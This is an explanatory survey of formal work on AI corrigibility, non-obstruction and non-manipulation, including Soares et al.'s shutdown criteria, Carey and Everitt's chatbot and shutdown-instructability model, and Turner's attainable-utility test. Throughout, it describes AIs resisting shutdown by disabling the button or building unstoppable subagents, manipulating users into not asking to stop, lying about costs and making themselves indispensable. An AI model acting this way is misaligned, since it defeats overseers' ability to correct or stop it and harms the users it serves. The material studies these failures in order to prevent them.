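# Non-obstruction and the avoidance of manipulation by AI: formal definitions, algorithms and costs

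## What obstruction and manipulation mean, and the models used to define them

Non-obstruction and non-manipulation are two properties that AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm, want in a system that acts on a person's behalf. Roughly, an AI obstructs people when its presence leaves them less able to get what they choose, and it manipulates them when it improperly influences what they choose. The everyday meanings of both words are too loose for a designer to write a training objective or for an assessor to decide whether a finished system has these properties. So most of the formal work starts from small mathematical models in which an AI acts, a person responds, and anyone can calculate who ends up better or worse off.

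Suppose a woman has a hotel booking she no longer needs and an AI assistant that handles her travel. She might ask it to cancel and be ignored. It might try to cancel but get no refund, because the day before it had moved the booking to a cheaper non-refundable rate. Or it might tell her, falsely, that cancelling costs as much as staying, so she never asks. In all three cases she pays for an empty room, but the records differ. An auditor would find a refused request in the first case, a failed one in the second and none in the third, where the assistant would get a perfect score for the share of requests it carried out.

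Ignoring the request and making it useless are clearly obstruction, and the lie about the fee is manipulation, but the line between the two is not sharp. The formal condition called non-obstruction requires that switching the AI on leaves the person no worse off for any goal in a stated set. The lie would violate this condition too, since the woman wanted her money and did not get it.

### The 2015 criteria for corrigible agents

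Much of this literature goes back to one workshop paper. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use the word "corrigible" for an AI that cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. They ask at least four things of such an agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
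3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new systems or modifies itself.

Non-manipulation needs to be listed separately because an AI could meet the other requirements and still lie to the person who controls the shutdown button. It could do this while obeying every shutdown command, keeping the button working, and building only obedient subsystems.

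An agent that maximises the expected value of some utility function U will usually collect more U if it keeps running, so it has an incentive to make shutdown less likely. Soares and colleagues mention disabling the shutdown code, blocking the shutdown button, building new agents that have no button, and psychologically manipulating the programmers so that they never press it.

For the shutdown case, they then turn the informal list into five requirements on the utility function. It must reward shutting down when the button is pressed, give the agent no incentive to prevent a press, give it no incentive to cause one, favour new agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise lead the agent to pursue its normal task. The third requirement matters because an agent rewarded too highly for shutting down has a reason to manipulate its programmers into pressing the button,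 for example by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five. Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility with a paraphrase of this list.

Shutdown is the favourite test case because it is the crudest correction and fits in a model small enough to solve by hand. Nobody in this literature expects to fit an advanced AI with a literal shutdown button.

### Decision processes and game trees

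The standard model of a single agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that gives the expected immediate reward for each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a repeating sequence of state, action and reward. The usual task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

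An example with invented numbers shows what this leaves out. Suppose a chatbot has two states, "talking" and "finished", and earns one point per turn of conversation. If it answers plainly, the user leaves after each turn with probability 0.2, so the expected conversation lasts 1/0.2 = 5 turns. If it adds a small guilt trip to every answer, the probability drops to 0.1 and the expected length doubles to 10, so the guilt trip is the optimal policy. The optimiser has solved the model correctly, but the model includes the user only as a probability of leaving and doesn't represent what the user wanted.

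An MDP also assumes that the agent observes the state. The 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats MDPs as a special case of partially observed MDPs. The partially observed model is the realistic one for an AI, because what a person wants is mostly hidden from it.

In a game tree, or extensive-form game, the person has moves of their own. The tree specifies the order of moves, what each player can do and knows at each point, any chance events, and the payoffs at the end of each branch. In the hotel booking, the assistant moves first, either keeping the flexible rate at £200 or swapping to the non-refundable one at £170. The woman then finds out whether she can travel, and keeps or cancels the booking. If she travels, the swap has saved her £30. If she can't, she loses £170 instead of nothing. The swap saves her money on average if the chance that she travels exceeds 0.85 (30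 × 0.85 = 170 × 0.15), but it still leaves her worse off in the branch where her plans change. A single reward number can't express the question of whether the assistant should judge the swap by its average result or by its result in every branch.

The 2015 shutdown model has the same shape: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again.

### Causal models with decisions in them

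Trees get large quickly, and they make it hard to see which variables depend on which. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) describes a graphical alternative, the causal game, which can be more compact. The single-agent version is the causal influence diagram, and most of the formal definitions of human control use it.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) combines such a diagram with explicit equations to form a structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"). It has three types of node: decision nodes, which the agent sets; utility nodes, which hold the payoffs; and structure nodes, called chance nodes in older work, which represent everything else. Each structure or utility node has a function that computes its value from its parents in the diagram and its own noise term. All the randomness in the model comes from these noise terms. An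 arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent can see that variable when it decides. A decision node has no function until a policy supplies one. Once the policy is specified, the value of every node can be computed from the noise terms.

An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the function that normally sets X with the constant x. The new value affects only the variables downstream of X. According to *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014), each move in a game also acts as an intervention on the game once the players have picked their strategies.

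### The chatbot example

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work with a future, highly competent chatbot whose makers have trained it to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. Some people value the conversation and some don't. Their model has six variables:

| Variable | Kind | Equation | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| M (manipulate) | decision | m is 0 or 1 | 1: the chatbot manipulates |
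| L (latent values) | structure | l is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2 | 1: the person values the conversation |
| H (human request) | structure | h = m ⊕ l | 0: the person asks it to shut down |
| O (obey) | decision | o is 0 or 1 | the chatbot's response to the request |
| S (shutdown) | structure | s = o | 0: the chatbot has shut down |
| U (utility) | utility | u = s(2l − 1) | the person's payoff |

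The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when the two inputs differ and 0 when they match. So without manipulation the request matches the person's values (h = l), and manipulation flips the request. The label on O is a little misleading, because o = 1 means "carry on" whatever the person asked, while obedience is the policy o = h.

In one run, the noise gives l = 0, meaning the person would rather stop, and the chatbot manipulates them (m = 1). Then h = 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, so the person does not ask to stop. The chatbot follows this instruction exactly (o = h = 1), so s = 1 and the conversation continues. The payoff is u = 1 × (0 − 1) = −1, which leaves the person worse off than if the chatbot had shut down, when the payoff would have been 0.

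Doing the same sum for both kinds of person and a few policies gives this:

| Policy | u if l = 0 | u if l = 1 | Expected u |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation, obey (m = 0, o = h) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| No manipulation, always carry on (m = 0, o = 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Manipulate, obey (m = 1, o = h) | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Manipulate, do the opposite of the request (m = 1, o = 1 − h) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The table includes two of the hotel assistant's failures: ignoring the request and talking the person out of it. It omits the failure where the request can no longer work, because s = o means that the chatbot can always shut down if it chooses to. The general shutdown problem that Carey and Everitt define relaxes this assumption. The agent's first decision can affect how its later decision influences the actual shutdown, for instance if it has created subagents that keep running.

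The toy model also shows what manipulation does to a person but not why a chatbot would do it. U is the person's payoff, and no node represents the chatbot's own reward, conversation time. If a reward node equal to s were added, the chatbot's best policy would be to continue regardless, with no need to manipulate anyone. A chatbot forced to obey would still gain nothing from manipulating, because it can't see l and the flip works equally in both directions, so the chance that h = 1 is 1/2 either way. A one-sided version of the model, in which h is the larger of m and l, supplies the missing incentive. A manipulated person then never asks to stop, so an obedient chatbot can raise the chance of continuing from 1/2 to 1 by manipulating, and a reward for conversation time gives it a reason to do so.

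### Seeing a request and forcing one

Under the original equations with m = 0, the expected effect on the person of carrying on after a shutdown request depends on whether the request was observed or caused by an intervention. If the chatbot observes H = 0, it can infer that l = 0, because only people who dislike the conversation ask to stop, so carrying on gives −1. If a toddler grabs the phone and hits "stop", that is the intervention do(H=0), which cuts the arrow from L to H. The request then carries no information about the phone's owner, so l is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, and carrying on gives (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 on average.

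The one-sided version gives a more practical reason to care about the difference. If the chatbot manipulates, nobody asks it to stop, so the probability of shutdown given an observed request is undefined. A check of past requests would find no disobedience. An intervention still gives a definite answer, because it forces a shutdown request and tests whether the chatbot stops. This is why Carey and Everitt write obedience as P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1.

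The timing of an intervention also matters. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) separates interventions made after agents have settled on their policies from those they know about beforehand and can adapt to. The obedience condition uses the first kind, so the chatbot's policy is held fixed. A chatbot that knew in advance that a stop request was coming might well choose a different policy, and its behaviour would then be poor evidence of how it treats requests it doesn't expect.

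### What a designer has to choose

Choosing between the policies in the table requires deciding what to protect. The chatbot that leaves people alone and obeys scores 1/2, and so does the one that flips their request and then does the opposite of it. Someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer either, but someone who wants the person's own request to decide what happens has to reject the second, however good its guesses are. The second chatbot's score also depends on the manipulation working as modelled. If it fails and the person reports honestly, the same policy shuts down on the people who like the conversation and keeps the others talking.

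The choice of baseline also changes the verdict. The chatbot that always carries on has an expected payoff of 0, the same as shutting it down, so it passes a test of "no worse than shutdown on average" even though half of its users get −1. It fails if the baseline is the honest, obedient chatbot, whose expected payoff is higher by 1/2.

A definition of manipulation can judge an agent's behaviour, incentives or intent. The 2015 criteria use the language of intent (the agent must not *attempt* to manipulate), while the five formal requirements concern incentives. Soares and colleagues argued for targeting incentives. They said that an agent penalised for deception still has a reason to influence its programmers' beliefs, so it will search for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception misses. They wanted a system that never runs this search. They also showed that behaviour is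 hard to judge from outside, since an action that lowers the chance of a button press may be manipulation, or it may be honest work that reassures the programmers, such as extra care in making a new subagent corrigible.

Carey and Everitt nevertheless defined their own condition, shutdown instructability, in terms of behaviour, mainly because an assessor can test it without access to the agent's internals and without assuming that the agent maximises anything. A condition on intent would first need a formal account of intent. They acknowledge that their condition describes an agent together with a particular human, so a policy that satisfies it with one person may fail it with another who is less attentive.

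## Testing whether an AI reduces what a person can achieve

Shutdown instructability concerns only the request to stop, while non-obstruction concerns everything a person might want. Carey and Everitt credit the idea of non-obstruction to Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who proposed it in 2020 as the underlying reason to want corrigible systems. Turner thought people want to be able to correct an AI mainly because they don't know exactly what they want from it, or may change their minds. If so, a designer can state the benefit of corrigibility directly, for each goal a person might have.

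### The definition

Here, a goal is a payoff function P that assigns a number to each way the game can end. The designer picks a set S of goals to protect. The goal-conditioned human policy, pol, takes a goal and returns what the person would do if they had that goal. For example, pol("paint the walls blue") is the person's plan for getting the walls blue. The AI has a policy π, which needn't maximise anything.

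The attainable utility V(P, s) is the expected payoff, scored by P, when the person follows pol(P) from the starting point s and the AI follows π. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if, for every P in S,

V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off).

To check this, an assessor fixes the AI's policy, because the AI can't see which goal the person has. For each goal, the assessor works out how a person with that goal would act, then plays the game through from "on" and from "off". Only the person's behaviour changes from goal to goal. So an AI can do well for many goals without guessing any of them, as long as the person's actions still affect the outcome.

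### Dogs, donuts and pancakes

In Turner's example, the person first decides whether to switch the AI on. If they leave it off, they can choose dogs or donuts but can't get pancakes. If they switch it on, the AI picks one of the three and the person has no further moves. No AI can pass the test in this game if some goals in S rank dogs highest and others rank donuts highest, because any fixed pick is worse for at least one of those goals than leaving the AI off.

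To give the AI a chance, let the person make a request after switching it on. With invented payoffs, the comparison looks like this:

| | Person wants dogs | Person wants donuts | Person wants pancakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from dogs | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Payoff from donuts | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Payoff from pancakes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Attainable utility, AI off** | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| AI always brings pancakes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
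| AI brings what the person requests | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI persuades everyone to request pancakes | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The AI that always brings pancakes fails the test for two of the three goals, though it greatly helps anyone who wants pancakes. Averaging payoffs across people could hide this failure. If a share p of people want pancakes and the rest want dogs or donuts, the average payoff is 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p with the AI off and 5(1 − p) + 10p = 5 + 5p with it on. The AI raises the average once p exceeds 5/13, or about 38%. If half the people want pancakes, the AI raises the average from 6 to 7.5 but obstructs the other half, whose payoff falls from 10 to 5.

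Turner uses "power" to mean a person's average ability to achieve goals drawn from some distribution. A non-obstructive AI can't reduce power under any distribution over S, since every term in the average stays the same or rises. Conversely, an AI that doesn't reduce power under any distribution over S is non-obstructive, because a distribution can put all its weight on one goal.

The AI that talks people into requesting pancakes would pass an audit that checks whether it did what people requested, as would the lying hotel assistant. But it fails this test, with the same numbers as the AI that ignores requests, because the test compares only what people end up with.

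### When choices stop tracking preferences

Turner also describes someone who asks an AI for help choosing shoes. If they would have ended up with the blue pair whatever their taste beforehand, the AI probably manipulated them. It also obstructed them with respect to most of the tastes they might have had.

The same thing happens in the pancake example. A request to the request-following AI reveals what the person wants, which is log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information if the three goals are equally likely. A request to the persuasive AI reveals nothing about the goal. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021), Turner contrasts this with honest persuasion, which introduces true considerations without filtering them, so people who like red shoes still buy red ones and people who like blue shoes still buy blue ones.

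A choice that doesn't depend on a person's preferences suggests manipulation but doesn't prove it. If an AI truthfully warns everyone in a building about a fire, they all leave regardless of their goals, and nobody is worse off. Choices can also still depend on preferences when the manipulation is severe. Suppose an AI persuades the people who want dogs to request donuts and the people who want donuts to request dogs. Their requests still reveal exactly what they want, but their payoffs fall from 10 to 0. The attainable-utility comparison classifies both cases correctly.

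The test doesn't detect manipulation that leaves the person's payoff unchanged. If pancakes were worth 10 under all three goals, the persuasive AI would score 10 for each and pass, even if it had lied to persuade the person. Turner claims only that non-obstruction rules out *harmful* manipulation, and he suspects that formal theories will have to account for manipulation indirectly like this. Someone who objects to the lie itself would need to add another condition, or describe the endings in enough detail that "got pancakes after being lied to" can have its own payoff.

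### Goals, time span and tolerance

The result can depend entirely on which goals S contains. If S contains only the goal of having pancakes, the AI that always brings pancakes passes. An AI that ruled as a dictator according to its makers' values at launch would pass for those values but obstruct most others. Turner wants S to be broad because the makers may have misjudged their own values. S can't include every goal, since every AI obstructs the goal "nobody ever activates an AI". A designer may also want to leave out goals that an AI shouldn't serve, such as torture. Turner also expects that, in practice, the more strongly an AI helps with any one goal, the fewer goals it will leave unobstructed.

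The time span matters because an AI can help at first and obstruct later. Suppose an accounting assistant saves a firm £100 a month, but after two years, moving the firm's records elsewhere costs £5,000. An owner who wants to change supplier after one year is £1,200 better off. An owner who wants to change after three years is £1,400 worse off. Turner suggests a span of about a year, and in later discussion a month, so that the arrival of another powerful AI doesn't dominate the comparison. Either span would miss the £5,000 fee. He also says that, strictly speaking, the condition should hold at later points while the AI is running as well as at activation, but he leaves this out of the definition to keep it simple.

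The test needs some tolerance to avoid trivial failures. If making a request takes a moment and the person who wants dogs gets 9.9 instead of 10, the AI violates the strict inequality. After a critic raised more serious cases, he and Turner agreed that a small margin would handle the likely ones. For example, the AI might have to preserve at least 98% of the attainable utility for each goal, so 9.9 would pass but 5 would fail. The critic wanted a rule for calculating the right margin for a given S, but didn't have one.

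The result of a percentage test also depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding 1,000 to every payoff in the table leaves the preferences unchanged, but the person who wants dogs now gets 1,005 with the pancake AI and 1,010 without it. The AI passes because 1,005 is 99.5% of 1,010. A margin in fixed units avoids this problem but depends on the size of the units. The designer therefore has to define the payoff scale before choosing a tolerance.

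### What "off" should mean

Turner himself points out two awkward results. A friendly, helpful AI counts as obstructive if activating it sets off a nuclear bomb through some freak chain of events. And if a hostile AI is about to kill everyone anyway, attainable utility with the new AI off is close to zero for every goal, so the new AI can kill everyone itself and count as non-obstructive.

Turner explains that the definition measures an AI's actual impact, not its intent. That seems fair for the bomb, since people really would be worse off, and an assessor could still say that the AI meant well. The explanation is much less convincing for the doomed world, where the AI passes while doing what the condition should prevent. For cases like this, Turner says to interpret "off" with some common sense, as what the designers could reasonably achieve by their own efforts within a limited time.

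One reader objected that if an AI fails to start, its owners will probably reboot it or start a very similar one. The "off" world then contains nearly the same AI, so the two worlds being compared are nearly the same. Turner gave the same answer, that the comparison should be with people doing things without the AI's help. This replaces a prediction of what would actually happen with a hypothetical world that somebody has to specify.

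A baseline that moves with the world can also miss harm that accumulates across many AIs. Turner imagines companies switching on a series of AIs that maximise clicks on adverts, each leaving people a little less able to pursue their own goals. If each AI cuts attainable utility by 1% and the tolerance is 2%, every AI passes, but after fifty of them people have about 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the attainable utility they started with. Turner proposes comparing with a fixed earlier state of the world, such as the early twenty-first century. That would reveal the decline, but a later AI that raised attainable utility from 61% to 62% would also fail because of harm that other systems had done.

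Carey and Everitt use shutdown as the baseline. Their version lists possible changes in the person's payoff function and pairs each with a change in how the person makes requests. For example, someone who comes to like the chatbot may also stop asking it to shut down. Under every pair of changes, the person has to do at least as well as they would if the AI shut down. This baseline is easier to work with because shutdown is an event inside the model, so its consequences follow from the equations.

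But the AI has already acted by the time a person could shut it down. Suppose the person could get 10 without ever activating the AI. Once activated, it makes itself indispensable, so that keeping it running gives 4 and shutting it down gives −5. The AI fails Turner's test, because 4 is less than 10, but passes the shutdown test, because 4 is more than −5. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this loophole. They prove that their version of non-obstruction is equivalent to obedience and vigilance under certain restrictions, and they need the extra requirement of caution to deal with indispensable AIs.

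### How good is the person at getting what they want?

The function pol must specify how a person would act for every goal in S, including goals they don't have. Several readers of Turner's proposal thought it had moved most of the difficulty into defining this function.

The test can assume that people pursue every goal competently. A critic objected that an AI could then satisfy the condition even if a small mistake would do people great harm. Suppose an AI delivers whatever a person requests, but a mistake on the request form leaves them with a utility of −100. For people who never make mistakes, attainable utility is 10 for all three goals in the breakfast game, so the AI passes. For people who make a mistake 5% of the time, attainable utility is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and those who wanted dogs or donuts would have been much better off without the AI.

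So pol should include people's mistakes. The critic argued that this creates a problem on the other side of the inequality. Without the AI, people might rush into building a world ideal for one narrow goal and poor for the rest. The AI then has to match that very high value for the narrow goal, even if a small sacrifice there would greatly benefit all the other goals. Non-obstruction permits a change that gives one goal +1 and the others 0, but forbids one that gives one goal −1 and all the others +10.

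The critic also thought that an AI might have to withhold useful information. Suppose a person can't yet tell whether they want P or Q, and their current plan is ideal for Q but only 40% as good for P. The AI knows of a plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. Almost anyone in that position would want to hear about it. But if telling the person would lead them to switch plans, it would lower the utility they could attain for Q, so strict non-obstruction requires the AI to keep quiet. Allowing a 2% margin would solve this case, but not one in which the better plan was only 90% as good for Q.

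Turner replied that he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why corrigibility is desirable, and had never proposed it as a constraint for an AI to optimise under. He compared the criticism to complaining that Kepler's laws don't get anyone to the moon. He added that corrigibility has the same weakness, since an AI that accepts every correction won't produce good outcomes for people who pursue their goals badly. He also thinks any account of corrigibility *should* depend on human abilities, because a hostile AI would be far less of an obstacle to people who were much cleverer than it.

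This is a good defence of the concept, and the point about corrigibility seems right, but it doesn't help much with testing. Turner says that nobody can work out pol for real people. Anyone assessing a particular AI therefore has to replace it with something cruder, such as a few assigned goals and a rough model of how people pursue them, and the accuracy of that model limits the accuracy of the assessment.

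Another objection is that people don't have fixed payoff functions. Turner agreed that the assumption is unrealistic, but defended it as a simplification for studying two-player games first. Without it, he said, the outcome-based definition may stop making sense, and designers may have to rely on whether the AI is *trying* not to obstruct anyone. One reader preferred a definition based on intent because an AI that tries to help might keep trying in new environments, whereas an assessor has to recalculate outcomes in each one. Turner agreed that using intent makes the results depend less on the environment.

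### Measuring how much a person can change the AI

An AI can be non-obstructive even if nobody can correct it. For example, it could hide, replace the small amount of energy it had used, and destroy itself once people built something better. Even an AI that never resists correction may act too fast for anyone to correct it. Turner's 2021 post, *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, therefore measures correction separately.

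It starts from a small game in which an AI can end up in state A, B or C. If the AI allows correction, people redirect it to A. If it disables correction, it can reach any of the three. If its reward depends only on the final state and is equally likely to be highest at any of them, accepting correction is optimal in a third of cases, and even then it is no better than disabling correction and going to A.

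The general model has a person and an AI who both act on each turn. The world then changes, and a fixed rule of the environment updates their policies. If the person types a new program into a terminal, for example, this rule is what installs it in the AI. The measure is

corrigibility = max I(person's policy now; AI's policy at a later time n),

given the current state and the AI's current policy. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. The maximum is over probability distributions on the policies that the person is mentally capable of following. Turner adapted the idea from empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions can determine what happens.

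Suppose a person has four policies, each of which installs a different new program in the AI. If the person chooses among them at random, the measure is log₂4 = 2 bits. If the AI disables the terminal, or manipulates the person into installing the same program every time, the measure drops to 0. If the AI blocks the installation half the time and keeps its original program, the measure is 1 bit. Copying the person's movements does not raise the measure, because the person then influences the AI's actions but not its policy.

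Turner treats persuasion differently from manipulation. In his example of a person and an AI choosing a wall colour, persuasion works on someone who is merely attempting to paint the wall, but not on someone determined to do it. Persuasion doesn't reduce the measure because the determined policy remains available. Manipulation has some probability of overriding the person whatever they do. One commenter objected that the designer of a real system would have to define manipulation before writing it into the environment this way, and that the AI could still use any form of it the designer forgot.

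The measure also ignores any harm that correcting the AI does to the person. As Turner points out, an AI would score highly if it killed someone just before adopting the policy they had asked for. It could also score highly by reliably installing the *opposite* of each requested policy. In *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, the commenter thought that the approach resembled their own earlier suggestion but still had several issues, which are set out in the discussion below Turner's post. Because the measure takes the best case over human policies, an AI could respond only to policies that nobody would choose, such as walking into a torture chamber before giving an instruction. It could also let people rewrite its behaviour only in situations that will never arise. Turner answered that he was proposing a measurement, not a solution. He warns in the post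 that the quantity is hard to measure and unsafe for a clever AI to optimise.

Even as a measurement, it counts policies whether or not they are worth having. Another reader imagined 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. An AI that lets people choose freely among the bad ones scores about 166 bits, compared with about 100 for an AI that offers all the good ones. The reader suggested weighting the possible changes by how much people would want them, and thought non-obstruction already captured what people care about much better. To set the weights, the designer would have to say what people might want, which is the same information that S and its payoff functions have to contain.

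## Obedience, vigilance and caution: conditions a policy must meet

Turner's test is hard to apply mainly because someone has to describe how a person would pursue every goal they might have. Carey and Everitt avoid most of that work by studying a single request with two possible values, "shut down" and "carry on". They expect this small case to be the key to the general one, since an AI that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections.

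### The shutdown problem

A shutdown problem is a structural causal influence model with one agent, two decisions and a path of influence

D₁ ⇢ H ⇢ D₂ ⇢ S ⇢ U.

D₁ is whatever the AI does before the person makes a request. H is the request, with H = 0 meaning "shut down". D₂ is the AI's response, S is 0 if the AI has actually shut down, and U is the person's utility. The dashed arrows can run through other variables. In the chatbot example, D₁ is the choice to manipulate and D₂ is the choice labelled "obey". (Thornley, a philosopher, uses "the shutdown problem" for something different: the engineering task of designing agents that shut down on command, don't try to cause or prevent the command, and otherwise pursue goals competently.)

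S equals 0 only if every subagent has stopped too. The model also covers the case where a person pulls the plug and the AI's response makes no difference. H has a fixed equation, like any other structure node, so the modeller can make the person as confused or inconsistent as needed. To study a longer interaction, the modeller can treat each time step as its own shutdown problem, with the current decision as D₂ and all previous ones as D₁.

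The modeller also has to define shutdown. For a chatbot, ending the conversation is enough, but cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. Carey and Everitt would ideally want shutdown to include handing control back responsibly.

A utility of 0 represents a neutral outcome, and a policy is "beneficial" if E[U] ≥ 0. The modeller must choose the zero point, which can be anywhere on the scale.

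### The three conditions

Obedience is a condition on the AI:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

If anything at all forces a shutdown request, the AI shuts down with certainty, even if nobody would otherwise have asked.

Vigilance is a condition on the person. Let i be everything the person has to go on when deciding whether to ask, which in the model means the values of all the variables with arrows into H. Let U₀ be the utility the person would get under do(S=0), with the AI forced to shut down. The person is vigilant if

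E[U | i] < E[U₀ | i] implies H = 0.

A vigilant person asks for shutdown whenever, given their information, shutdown would be better for them on average than what would happen otherwise. They may also ask in other cases. The AI *ensures* vigilance if, given its policy, the person is vigilant with probability 1.

Both expectations use the true probabilities given i, whatever the person believes. So someone who doesn't ask because the AI has talked them into false optimism is not vigilant. The left-hand side also depends on what the AI will actually do. If the AI is certain to shut down anyway, the two sides are equal, and the person can be vigilant without asking.

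Caution concerns the state in which a shutdown would leave the person:

E[U₀] ≥ 0.

A policy that meets all three conditions is shutdown instructable.

### What goes wrong without each one

Carey and Everitt give names to two of the chatbot's policies. "Respect-obey" leaves the person alone and does what they ask, and "manipulate-invert" flips the person's request and then does the opposite of it. Naming the other two combinations in the same way gives this table:

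| Policy | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Cautious | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | yes | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| Respect-invert | no | yes | yes | −1/2 |
| Manipulate-obey | yes | no | yes | −1/2 |
| Manipulate-invert | no | yes | yes | 1/2 |

All four are cautious because a chatbot that has shut down always leaves the person at 0.

Respect-invert shows why obedience is needed. Everyone who dislikes the conversation asks to stop, as they should, but the chatbot keeps talking to them and shuts down for the people who are enjoying it. Manipulate-obey would stop for anyone who asked, but it gets the same score because its manipulation keeps the people who should ask from asking.

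A failure of caution needs a different example from the chatbot. Suppose an accounting assistant moves a firm's books into a format only it can read, and then does the accounts badly. Compared with never having had the assistant, the firm is at −3 if it keeps running and at −5 if it shuts down, because then nobody can read the books. The owner is therefore right not to ask for shutdown, and the assistant would stop the moment anyone told it to. So it is obedient and ensures vigilance, but the firm is still at −3. Caution is meant to rule out indispensable AIs like this one.

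Whether an AI counts as cautious depends on where the modeller puts the zero. Suppose a person could have had 10 by never activating an AI, but activates it, and the AI then arranges things so that letting it carry on gives 4 and shutting it down gives 1. The AI is cautious if the zero is at 0, but not if the modeller moves the zero up to the 10 the person could have had without it.

Caution also has to hold only on average, whereas obedience and vigilance have to hold with probability 1. An AI that leaves half its users at +5 after a shutdown and the other half at −5 meets the caution condition exactly, although it has made itself indispensable to the second half.

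### Why the three together guarantee a benefit

Carey and Everitt first prove that any shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial (Proposition 6). To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose an agent plans delivery routes for a small firm, and the owner sees a green, amber or red light before deciding whether to stop it.

| Light | Probability | Utility if the agent carries on | Utility if it shuts down |
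|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.6 | 5 | 1 |
| Amber | 0.3 | −10 | 0 |
| Red | 0.1 | −40 | −2 |

An agent that nobody ever stopped would be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = −4. Stopping it every time gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.4, so the agent is cautious.

On amber and red, the owner is better off if the agent stops. Vigilance means the owner asks it to stop, and obedience means it does, so the owner gets the shutdown utility. On green, the owner is better off if the agent continues. If the owner lets it run, the expected utility is 0.6 × 5 + 0 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.8. If the owner stops it on green too, the expected utility is 0.4. Either way, the owner does at least as well as with shutdown under every light, so E[U] ≥ E[U₀]. Caution gives E[U₀] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0, which completes the proof.

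The averaging step depends on the light coming on before the agent responds to the request. Because of this order, forcing a shutdown afterwards doesn't change how often each light appears.

A single gap in the chain voids the guarantee. If the agent ignores the owner only on red, or the owner fails to notice red, the total drops from 2.8 to −1 (3 + 0 − 4).

An AI can meet the guarantee without being useful. For example, an AI that switches itself off as soon as anyone activates it, and does no damage in the process, is shutdown instructable.

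The proof also doesn't require full obedience, only that the AI comply with requests people actually make. Carey and Everitt call a policy *weakly* shutdown instructable if it ensures vigilance, is cautious and satisfies P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, meaning that it never carries on after an actual shutdown request. Weak instructability is enough for a benefit with the person as they are, and full obedience matters only when the person might have been different.

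### An AI that stops without being asked

Vigilance takes effort, and nobody can watch an AI all the time. Some designers would rather have an AI that acts on the person's values without waiting for instructions. Carey and Everitt's version of this for shutdown is shutdown alignment:

E[U | i] < E[U₀ | i] implies P(S = 0 | i) = 1,

for every i that can occur. This is the vigilance formula with the AI's shutdown in place of the person's request. The AI has to shut down whenever the person, on their own information, would be better off if it did.

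The condition simplifies because, if the AI is certain to shut down given i, then E[U | i] = E[U₀ | i] and the left-hand inequality is false. So a policy is shutdown aligned exactly when, for every i, the AI's behavior is at least as good on average as shutting down. Averaging over i again gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀], so a shutdown aligned policy that is also cautious is beneficial.

Every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned (Proposition 9), because vigilance and obedience together produce a shutdown whenever one is needed. But a shutdown-aligned policy need not be shutdown instructable. Manipulate-invert, for example, stops for exactly the people who dislike the conversation but never does what anyone asks.

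Oddly, manipulate-invert also ensures vigilance. The manipulated people who dislike the conversation don't ask to stop, but the formula doesn't require them to, because the conversation will stop anyway. Of the three conditions, manipulate-invert fails only obedience. That failure matters if the person's wishes change, though it may seem a technicality while the chatbot always gets the right answer.

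Suppose the person no longer cares about the conversation and only wants to be obeyed. They get +1 if the chatbot does what they ask and −1 if it doesn't, and their requests follow the same rule as before. Manipulate-invert always does the opposite of the request, so the person gets −1 every time. If something forced the chatbot to shut down, the person would get +1 in the half of cases where they had asked for shutdown and −1 in the other half, for an average of 0. Carey and Everitt use this gap between −1 and 0 to prove that a shutdown-aligned AI can be obstructive (Proposition 15). Respect-obey would give the same person +1 every time.

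### Non-obstruction as obedience plus vigilance

To make "obstructive" precise in a shutdown problem, Carey and Everitt write each change in the person as a new equation for U and, if the modeller wants, a new one for H as well. A policy is non-obstructive for a list of such changes if, after every one of them,

E[U] ≥ E[U₀].

The inequality is not strict, and *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), a thesis that reprints the paper as a chapter, uses the same sign. It must allow equality because an AI that always shuts down does exactly as well as shutdown, so a strict inequality would make it obstructive to everyone.

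In a comment on Turner's original post, Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Theorem 14 comes close to confirming this for shutdown. A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all *vigilance-preserving* changes, meaning those that leave the person vigilant in every case where they were vigilant before.

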